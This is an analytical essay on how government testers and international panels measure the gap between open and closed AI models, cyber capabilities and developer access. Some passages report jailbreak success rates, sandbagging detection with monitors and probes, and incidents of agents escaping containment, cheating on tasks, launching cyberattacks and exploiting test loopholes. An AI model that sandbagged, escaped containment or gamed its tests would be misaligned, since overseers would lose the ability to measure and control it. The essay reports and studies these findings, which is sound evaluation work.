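Suppose closed models score 50 in January, 60 in May and 80 in September, while open models score 52 in July and 61 in October. Open models took six months to match the first closed model and five to match the second, so the gap seems to be closing. By December no open model has matched the third, so all we know is that its lag is at least three months. If an open model first reaches 80 the following September, that lag will be twelve months, and the gap was widening all along. AISI marks unmatched models with dotted lines on its charts, but someone who reads only the headline figure won't know about them.

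Testers can also measure the lag backwards, from a new open model to the closed model it most closely matches. By this method, October's open model is five months behind because it is level with May's closed model, and September's score of 80 does not affect the result. Testers can calculate this lag as soon as an open model comes out, but the figure soon goes out of date, because the lag grows by a month every month until a better open model appears.

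Neither method measures how much more capable the closed models are. An open model that trails by 200 points is four months behind if closed models gain 50 points a month, but only two months behind if they gain 100. So when progress speeds up, the difference in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

### Four months or eight

AISI took both of its 2025 estimates of the gap between open and closed models from outside data. Open models were about four months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combined eight benchmarks of maths, coding, languages and reasoning. They were eight months behind on METR's time horizons, a figure AISI describes as an upper bound.

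AISI suggests two reasons for the difference. Developers behind the leaders may tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or open models may be worse at long agentic tasks. If the first reason is right, the four-month figure understates the gap between open and closed models. If the second is right, both figures could be accurate, and open models catch up sooner at answering questions than at carrying out long attacks as agents.

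The report's summary says that the gap has narrowed over the past two years, but the body says that it narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025 and that its size since then has depended on the test. The evidence for narrowing in 2025 is therefore weak.

### AISI's own cyber comparison

In July 2026 AISI published an estimate of the lag between named models, based on its own cyber tests. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. The Chinese models matched the same US models when AISI used a larger set of tasks and 20 times the token budget.

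On the simulated company network The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. Combining this with other results, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months between open and closed models, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

One result falls outside that range. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. That puts V4-Pro more than seven months behind the frontier on this test. AISI treats its cyber range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks cyber skills or because it loses track of a long plan. Still, the gap was larger on the longer test, as AISI's second explanation for the 2025 difference would predict.

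AISI counted backwards, so the comparison leaves out the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Price affects how capabilities spread. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, although extra runs help little if the model always stalls at the same step.

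### The American tests of Chinese models

The US government's centre for testing AI models is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It published its assessments under the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, describes CAISI's first public evaluation of Chinese models. It compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and one American model cost 35% less for similar performance. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly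 malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives and how many people downloaded the models.

In December 2025 CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber security and maths. CAISI's scores only partly support this. Both models solved 40% of the cyber tasks in Cybench, but on CVE-Bench, another set of cyber tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%.

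CAISI first gave a lag in months in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro. To combine scores from many benchmarks, CAISI used item response theory, a method for analysing school exams in which the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converts ability into points on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI also fitted trend lines to each country's record-setting models and found that China was roughly eight months behind.

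DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro level with models about two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to suit the result, and some of them were private. The comparison supports AISI's suspicion that well-known benchmarks overstate the capabilities of models from developers who are trying to catch up. However, outsiders cannot check the private tests.

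The eight-month lag also combines very uneven results. V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6, a model about two months older, on all three maths benchmarks but scored far lower on a private software test (44% against 60%) and on abstract reasoning (46% against 63%). CAISI weighted five fields equally, so a different choice of fields would have produced a different lag.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, dropped abstract reasoning from the list of benchmarks. It found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The fall in the estimated lag from eight months to six could therefore come partly from dropping a field in which V4-Pro had done badly. On cyber tasks, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, which puts the lag at four months. This result is better supported because AISI had found the same match using different tasks.

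The private security firms Graphistry and Semgrep reached a different conclusion about GLM-5.2. They found it on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding weaknesses, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). On CAISI's ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. Open models may catch up sooner in the skills that defenders use most than in building attacks.

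### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's release. This was four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, so defenders had a result before attackers could download the model.

On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, so Kimi K3 was about three months behind if a single success is enough. But the strongest closed models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts.

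The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which uses 41 weaknesses in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The strongest models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 achieved it on none. AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone. They did not estimate Kimi K3's lag in months.

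Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and CAISI published its assessment of the model on 17 September. In early December, that was still the newest model assessment on NIST's news list. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The researchers, who work at Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

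Fasano and colleagues also write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks on its own, but the two may not be equally good at it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release was early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

| Source | Open models | Test | Lag |
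|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, December 2025 | Not named | Artificial Analysis index | 4 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | Not named | METR time horizons | Up to 8 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four fields | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber security | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
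| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Almost 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not form a trend. The lag for GLM-5.2 alone ranges from four months to almost seven, and that spread is as large as most of the apparent changes from one year to the next.

### Naming the models

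CAISI's evaluations of V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 list each model's score on each benchmark, so other researchers can repeat the public tests and challenge the results. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI responded that it was well below even Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Readers can't check the Trends Report's comparison in this way, because AISI does not say which open model matched which closed one.

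The Kimi K3 assessment mixes the two, naming the Chinese models but giving only an average for the "most cyber-capable" American ones. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports ExploitBench scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the unnamed American models. About a week earlier, CAISI had published a score of 41% for GPT-5.5, a model from April. Kimi K3 looks far behind the American average but fairly close to GPT-5.5. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is rough, since GLM-5.2's score on the same benchmark rose from 21% to 24% between the two reports. Without the American models' names and release dates, readers cannot work out how far behind them Kimi K3 is in time.

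CAISI also tests American models before release, under agreements described in CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But all the assessments of individual models on NIST's news list since June 2025, when CAISI took that name, are of Chinese models.

### Security or competition?

CAISI's instructions openly combine security testing with promoting American AI. They include testing "adversary" systems for security flaws, and NIST also lists ensuring American dominance of international standards among the centre's tasks. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) adds another task, supporting the adoption of American AI abroad. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates".

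Chinese critics see such work as part of a campaign to hold China back. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The preface to a Chinese translation of the think tank's report, in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), dismisses the report's warnings as material for lobbying the American government.

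CAISI's record partly supports this objection. Some of its measures, such as political censorship and download counts, may help buyers and diplomats but do not show how fast dangerous abilities spread. Its safeguard tests also compared open models without added filters to American services with their filters on. This reflects how people would use a downloaded model, but it means the tests partly measure the difference between open and closed release rather than between countries.

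The capability results are harder to dismiss. CAISI has published findings that do not help American companies. It found that V4-Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attempt to hijack it when it was working as an agent. The British institute, which has no duty to promote American AI, found GLM-5.2 comparable in cyber security to the same closed model that CAISI had matched it with.

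Political control may harm the timing of published results more than the scores themselves. Daniel Remler, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, wrote in Just Security in August 2026 that CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the government then held the results for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. AISI values the lag between closed and open models because it gives defenders time to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar open ones arrive. With a lag of four to seven months, a delay like the one Remler describes could use up most of that time.

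Governments could measure that preparation time without comparing countries. In CAISI's December 2025 results, the American open-weight model gpt-oss solved 49.5% of the Cybench tasks and Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40%, so the more capable downloadable model on that test was American. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wants the United States to build an open-weight alternative to the Chinese models. If that effort succeeded, American companies might win back customers, but attackers could download the model too.

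## Reviews of published research by international panels

Unlike AISI and CAISI, which test models themselves, the *International AI Safety Report* reviews research published by testers, universities and AI companies, and assesses what the evidence supports. It can therefore cover subjects that no single institute could test, from household robots to the labour market. However, its figures can be no more accurate or recent than the measurements it draws on.

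### Who writes and who comments

BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary by a British research institute, describes the second edition as a 220-page document with 1,451 references and over 100 expert authors. Bengio and colleagues list only 33 writers under the chair, and the count of over 100 also includes people who advised them or commented on drafts.

Outside specialists first review early drafts on their own subjects. The writers then combine the drafts and send the result out for wider review. The reviewers include an Expert Advisory Panel. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one panel member; the United States is not among the countries. Twenty-four senior advisers also comment, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton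 and Stuart Russell. About 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies comment too, and the companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The panel gives only technical feedback, so a government's nominee can object to a finding but not block it. This protects the text from diplomatic bargaining, but it also means that no government has agreed to the findings, and a minister who dislikes one can ignore it. The companies' role is more awkward because they comment on an assessment of their own products. They can catch factual errors that nobody else would notice, but they have an interest in how the writers describe the risks.

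The report describes the remaining gaps in the evidence and the difficulties facing policymakers, but does not recommend policies. Its section on cyber attacks, for example, explains that strict limits on AI help with hacking could also hamper the people who defend networks, and leaves governments to decide where to set the limits.

### Short updates between editions

The group added Key Updates because a yearly report was too slow, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* when the first update came out in October 2025.

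The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* was shorter and needed fewer people. It had 16 writers and two interim leads, and all 16 writers went on to work on the 2026 edition. The advisory panel again gave technical feedback, but the writers thank only five outside experts by name for their comments and list no companies or civil society groups as reviewers. The Second Key Update, published six weeks later, did have contributors from civil society and industry. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) names four from Australia.

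In that update, which dealt with risk management, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a document in which a developer describes the tests and precautions it intends to use as its models improve. The number had more than doubled in 2025. The count gives little evidence of whether the companies act on these intentions.

No Key Update appears to have followed the February 2026 edition. The Australian department's page, revised on 1 June 2026, still listed only two Key Updates. By early December, ten months had passed since the newest text in the series, longer than the gap before the first update.

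### The indicators

The First Key Update's headline coding result is a success rate of over 60% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of small and medium-sized problems from real software projects. The best models solved about 40% of these problems in late 2024 and almost none at the start of that year. The update warns that models may have memorised some of the test, citing a study in which up to 35% of the models' text matched the benchmark's problems word for word, compared with 18% for similar coding tests. On LiveCodeBench Pro, whose makers tried to prevent this, the best model, working without outside tools, solved 53% of medium problems and none of the hard ones.

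In mathematics, the main milestone was the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025, where several models solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The 2026 edition adds results from FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems written by professional mathematicians. The best models scored under 2% when FrontierMath came out in 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-5 later reached about 25%.

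For science, the First Key Update relies partly on Humanity's Last Exam, which has more than 2,500 expert-written questions in over 100 subjects. The best models answered about 26% correctly in August 2025, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024. The update cites an analysis by the research group FutureHouse. According to its title, about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong. Errors on that scale matter little when models score 26%, but they could cause a model with a nearly perfect score to lose marks for correct answers.

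These are mostly problems with clear answers, and the review compares them with tests that more closely resemble office work. The best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer service simulation and 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm. On open-ended web tasks, such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time. These results were more useful than the Olympiad medals for policymakers interested in AI's effect on jobs, but they have probably become outdated just as quickly.

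The International AI Safety Report also covers adoption. In a 2025 survey, 51% of professional software developers used AI tools daily, although 47% of respondents distrusted them. The 2026 edition reports at least 700 million weekly users of leading systems. Over half the population used AI in some countries, but the share was probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

The most unusual indicator is how AI companies acted when they could not rule out a danger. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model reached a level the company treats as an early warning.

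A burdensome precaution is better evidence of concern than a press statement. But each company had set its own threshold, and "could not rule out" can mean anything from a remote possibility to a strong suspicion. The three decisions show that developers had lost confidence in an earlier reassurance, but not how much help a model would give.

### One judgement in three texts

The length of software tasks that agents can complete shows how the series' judgements have changed. The January 2025 figures come from the two later texts, which include figures from a year earlier as a starting point.

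| Text | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success | Description of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 18 minutes | Under 10 minutes | Small tasks in limited demonstrations |
| October 2025 | Over 2 hours | Not in the headline findings | Some tasks of many steps, mostly in controlled settings |
| February 2026 | Just over 2 hours | 25 to 30 minutes | Half-hour tasks "reliably", but no projects lasting days |

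Capability rose sharply between the first two texts but hardly changed between the second and third, because both of those rely on METR's measurements, and the figures match METR's first results for GPT-5. Their headline figures use different success rates, so someone who compared only the summaries would see "over two hours" become "about half an hour" and might conclude that AI had got worse.

The February wording is more cautious and probably the better guide for an employer, but both summaries could easily have included both figures. A series meant to show change should keep the same headline measure or state when it changes.

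*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the January 2025 edition, points out that the edition's own writers found it hard to estimate by technical means what general-purpose AI can do. It also argues that reliability is related to safety but is not the same thing. A system that performs a task correctly nine times in ten can still be dangerous in a hospital, because safety depends on what happens when it fails and who is there to notice.

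### Grades in words

The report's 2026 edition lists things that "most experts agree" general-purpose AI can and cannot do, without scoring progress. According to the list, AI could hold a fluent conversation in many languages, write code for narrow tasks and solve well-posed science problems at graduate level. It could not carry out projects lasting several days on its own, do useful housework through a robot, or solve problems that need "novel insight". The list is easy to use, but it is not based on a vote or survey, so readers cannot tell whether "most" means 55% of experts or 95%.

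The writers describe AI systems' uneven ability as "jagged". Systems that passed graduate exams miscounted objects in a picture, and a pop-up advert on a website could cause an agent to fail its whole task. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. Averaging such results would misstate how well the models work for either group of users.

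The section on cyber attacks asks separately whether a kind of attack is increasing, whether AI is capable of helping, and whether AI helped to cause the increase. It judges it "very likely" that AI contributed to the increase in phishing and deepfakes, but considers its contribution to the theft of data and passwords limited. It gives reasons for these judgements instead of percentages, whereas the IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. The First Key Update contains one phrase with a number, "almost certainly (95–100% confidence)", in a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

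The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also acknowledges that its 96 contributors still differed on questions "minor and major". Later texts in the series usually show disagreement by presenting studies with conflicting results. In large workplace experiments, developers with AI completed 26% more tasks; in a smaller trial, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. The First Key Update suggests that experience, project complexity and the tools may explain the difference. A reader of either study alone would have drawn the wrong general conclusion. Reviews are well suited to comparing such results, which a single testing body cannot easily do.

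### Emerging risks and the year 2030

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is limited to "emerging risks" because Bengio and colleagues think the evidence dilemma is sharpest where scientists know least. The choice makes sense for a group with limited time, especially as a UN panel was about to cover the broader subjects. But leaving out bias and privacy, where many harms are documented, shifts the report's balance towards dangers that are harder to prove. The report states that including a risk does not mean it is likely. It also still covers labour markets and human autonomy, and has a section on making society more resilient, which partly answers the complaint that the series treats safety as a technical problem.

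To describe the future, they used four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with much human support | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work of a useful assistant | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks that take people a month | Moore's law in computer chips |
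| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The paper calls all four scenarios plausible and reports little agreement on which is most likely. That is honest, but it gives a finance ministry no way to weigh a plan for one scenario against a plan for another. Scenarios are most useful when they come with early signs that would distinguish them. The paper suggests a few things to watch, such as results on real-world tasks and the rate of improvement in algorithms, but does not link particular values to particular scenarios.

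The writers also extend the trend in task length. Agents could complete half-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and the length of task they could complete at that rate had been doubling about every seven months. Starting from August 2025, this gives roughly 95 hours by January 2030, or 12 working days, in line with the writers' projection of tasks lasting several days. Over so many years, the result is very sensitive to the doubling time. At 4.6 months, a rate that fits METR's results since October 2024, the same calculation gives about 1,470 hours, or 37 working weeks. The writers' projection was therefore cautious even compared with data that was partly available at the time.

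The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts that can be checked against later results. The experts it asked gave a 50% chance that models would reach 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. In a separate pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that six years of AI advances would soon happen in two. "Superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields, gave an 8% chance.

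### Old figures and borrowed ones

The 2026 edition was published about two months after its cut-off for evidence, but the evidence was often older than that. Its task-length figures describe GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. Between GPT-5's release and the edition's publication, task length would have grown by about 80% if it doubled every seven months, or by almost 150% if it doubled every 4.6 months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the edition, and METR later estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, compared with just over two hours in the edition.

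Review by so many people takes time, but a faster process would catch fewer errors, and even this one missed some. The First Key Update describes an AI system that found 77% of the "synthetic" vulnerabilities in a hacking contest, meaning flaws that the organisers had planted. The body of the 2026 edition also explains that the organisers introduced them, but its executive summary gives the result as 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". That phrase is not exactly false, because the planted flaws were in real code, but it makes the result sound far more worrying, and most ministers will read only the summary.

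Dependence on AI companies' own figures is harder to fix. In its reference list, the series puts an asterisk beside any source that a company published, and beside preprints where at least half the authors work for one. This simple and useful practice also shows how much of the evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from the developers. The 2026 edition's chart of models' performance on tasks related to biological and chemical weapons draws only on documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic also produced one of the main studies behind the edition's finding that AI now helps novices substantially more than the internet does.

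Independent data come from few sources. METR supplies the task lengths, while Epoch AI, a research organisation, supplies the main benchmark chart, the estimates of computing power and the companies' revenues. If METR's method exaggerates growth, every review that cites its results will repeat the error. Having advisers nominated by many countries gives some assurance that the writers summarised the research fairly, but it does not make the underlying measurements more reliable.

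### The 2026 edition by December

Several capability findings were out of date within months. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July, is the easiest way to check them because it gives newer scores on some of the same tests.

| Test | Earlier score in the Safety Report series | Score in the UN report |
|---|---|---|
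| FrontierMath | About 25% | 88% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 26% | 45% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | Over 80% | About 95% |

The experts' median forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 75%. The best score reported by the UN passed that in the first half of 2026. The forecast covered undergraduate-level problems, while the UN's figure also includes much harder ones, so the comparison, if anything, understates how much the experts underestimated progress.

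The same score undermines the judgement that AI could not solve problems needing novel insight. According to Bengio and colleagues, about a quarter of the FrontierMath problems are research-level questions that take leading mathematicians hours or days. Even if all the problems the best model missed (12% of the total) were in that quarter, it would still have solved about half of the research-level questions.

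The 2026 edition stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyber attack, and that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attack sequences. Two months later Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack, and by December two OpenAI models had reliably defeated the harder Zero Energy network. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, typically worked for almost two days per successful run, so the finding about projects lasting days also looks out of date, at least where success is easy to recognise.

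The statement about real attacks has not held up either. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September, Bengio, who chairs the report, said that AI agents from leading companies had escaped their containment, cheated on tasks and "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks". In February, the report had found no such attacks.

In this edition, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and they judged that current systems lacked the ability to operate this way. An agent that escapes a test and attacks another system meets the first part of this definition, but meets the second only if people cannot stop it. In AISI's own incident that summer, staff ended the runs within an hour of the alert. The events show that the relevant abilities had advanced quickly, but those that people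 managed to end do not count as loss of control under this definition.

The edition's warning that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them has held up better, and AISI's findings on cheating later in the year are consistent with it. The series has been more reliable on the weaknesses of measurement than on the limits of the models, perhaps because a single new model can disprove a claim that AI cannot yet do something.

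### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions and include scientists from the United States, China and Russia. They serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and Maria Ressa of the Philippines co-chair the panel. The members had full discretion over the preliminary report. It expresses their "broad consensus", so no member has to endorse every point.

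The UN panel has a wider task than Bengio's other group. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) examined risks from general-purpose AI and ways to manage them, and did not try to assess all its benefits. The UN panel covers opportunities as well as risks across seven domains, including health, education, the economy, human rights and child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN panel published its report days before governments were due to meet in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

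The panel measures progress at the frontier with METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks into one score. The index rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards. The doubling time for METR's time horizons fell from 6.6 months before October 2024 to 4.6 months afterwards. A combined index is less vulnerable to saturation than a single test, but readers cannot tell from a rise in the score which abilities improved.

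Many of the panel's other figures describe who has AI. The United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China held 15%. Over a billion people used conversational AI every week, yet AI developers build and test their models for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. These figures are little help in judging how capable a model is, but they may matter more than a small gain in maths scores to a government that will never train a model.

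The UN panel describes its work as relevant to policy without prescribing it, but it comes closer to giving advice than Bengio's other group does. For example, it states that legal incentives "are needed" for companies to develop safer systems. Its language about the models is also firmer. In October 2025, the First Key Update reported a small number of demonstrations, mostly in laboratories, in which models misled their testers. Nine months later, the UN panel wrote that deception was "increasingly observed in practice". The change is partly due to new evidence, and the rest may be due to the panel having different writers.

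The two groups' agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because they share people and sources. Besides Bengio, at least two senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel. Both groups use Epoch AI's charts and METR's task lengths, and both describe the same "evidence dilemma". In the UN press release, the envoy Amandeep Singh Gill called the realities in the panel's report "independently verified", but the panel independently assessed published research and did not repeat the measurements. The panel's report also shows signs of haste. Its statistic about how many of today's jobs are new starts from 1945 in the executive summary and from 1940 in the chapter on the economy.

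The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may respond to events more quickly, however. Its *Preliminary Report* page promises short briefs on fast-moving subjects and a full annual report for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. In September 2026 the panel was already warning that agents had breached safeguards during a security test involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to International Business Times UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). Bengio's other group created the Key Update to cover developments of this kind.

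## How the reports depend on developers for access

A government tester can use a released model on the same terms as any customer. The tester needs the developer's help to test a closed model before release, or without the filters that block dangerous requests. AISI's results therefore depend partly on the access companies agree to give it, and the reviews by Bengio's group and the UN panel depend on what companies agree to publish.

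### What AISI receives

AISI explains in the Trends Report's appendix that developers give it access to checkpoints through an API, which lets AISI's software send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. Sometimes AISI gets this access before public release, or the checkpoint has different safeguards from the public version. AISI often cannot fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task.

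In October 2024, AISI said it focuses on models likely to match or beat the best available. To test them well, it asked developers for a version of each model not trained to refuse harmful requests, control over the other safeguards, fine-tuning access, and regular technical discussions with their staff. In December 2025, AISI still often lacked fine-tuning access.

Differences in safeguards can create a false trend. Suppose a model can do 60% of a set of tasks but refuses a fifth of them at random. It will score 48%. If the developer gives AISI the next model without safeguards, and that model is no more capable, it will score 60%. The chart will show a 12-point gain that came entirely from better access. If developers strengthen their safeguards and AISI cannot switch them off, the chart can also hide real progress. AISI does not mark the kind of access behind each point on its charts,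 so readers cannot correct for either effect.

The lack of fine-tuning makes scores too low but need not distort the trend. The trend is still right if every model scores five points too low, but it is too flat if newer models have more abilities that only further training would bring out. A criminal using a closed model through the developer's service may not be able to retrain it either, so AISI's scores are a fair guide to that danger, but they are a worse guide to what someone could do with stolen weights.

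An ordinary API also returns a model's answers but not its internal activity, which makes it harder to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. AISI tested monitors that read a model's output and probes that look for signs of deception in its internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both became less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. AISI then ran a monitor over more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no cases of a model reasoning about underperforming. This is good evidence that the models weren't openly sandbagging in their written reasoning, but AISI acknowledges that its monitors could miss other kinds of sandbagging.

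AISI dates some checkpoints to the model's first release even though it tested them later, which also distorts trends. Suppose a model scored 20% at its release in January 2024 and 30% by the time AISI tested it, and a model released a year later scored 50%. The chart would show 20 points of progress over the year instead of 30. With early access to recent models, the developer may keep improving a model after AISI tests it, so the released version can be better than its point on the chart. Both errors make progress look slower than it was.

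AISI's results can depend heavily on which version of a model it receives. In May 2026, it reported that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulated network attack twice as often as the earlier one. Both checkpoints had the same name and original release date, so the dating rule in the Trends Report would plot the new result at that date, as if the model had been that capable from the start. If AISI had never received the newer checkpoint, its published figure would have stayed at half the new rate. Plotting each checkpoint at its own date would fix the chart, but AISI would need the developer to supply the date.

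### Voluntary agreements

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on companies' goodwill. AISI called its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary" in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (September 2025). Adam Beaumont, then AISI's director, listed several agreements in a review of 2025, and Microsoft signed another in May 2026.

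| Developer | Agreement | What the public accounts promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere | Memoranda with the British government | To work with AISI |
| Google DeepMind | Research memorandum, December 2025 | Shared data, joint publications, and research on monitoring models' reasoning and on AI's emotional and economic effects |
| Microsoft | Partnership, May 2026 | Work on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on sensitive conversations |

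These accounts describe the aims of the agreements more than their terms. Neither *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) nor Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* gives a minimum number of days for testing or lists the model versions AISI will receive. Microsoft signed agreements with AISI and CAISI at the same time. CAISI said its agreement would let it evaluate models before deployment, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Microsoft mentions testing its frontier models under the AISI agreement but doesn't say when.

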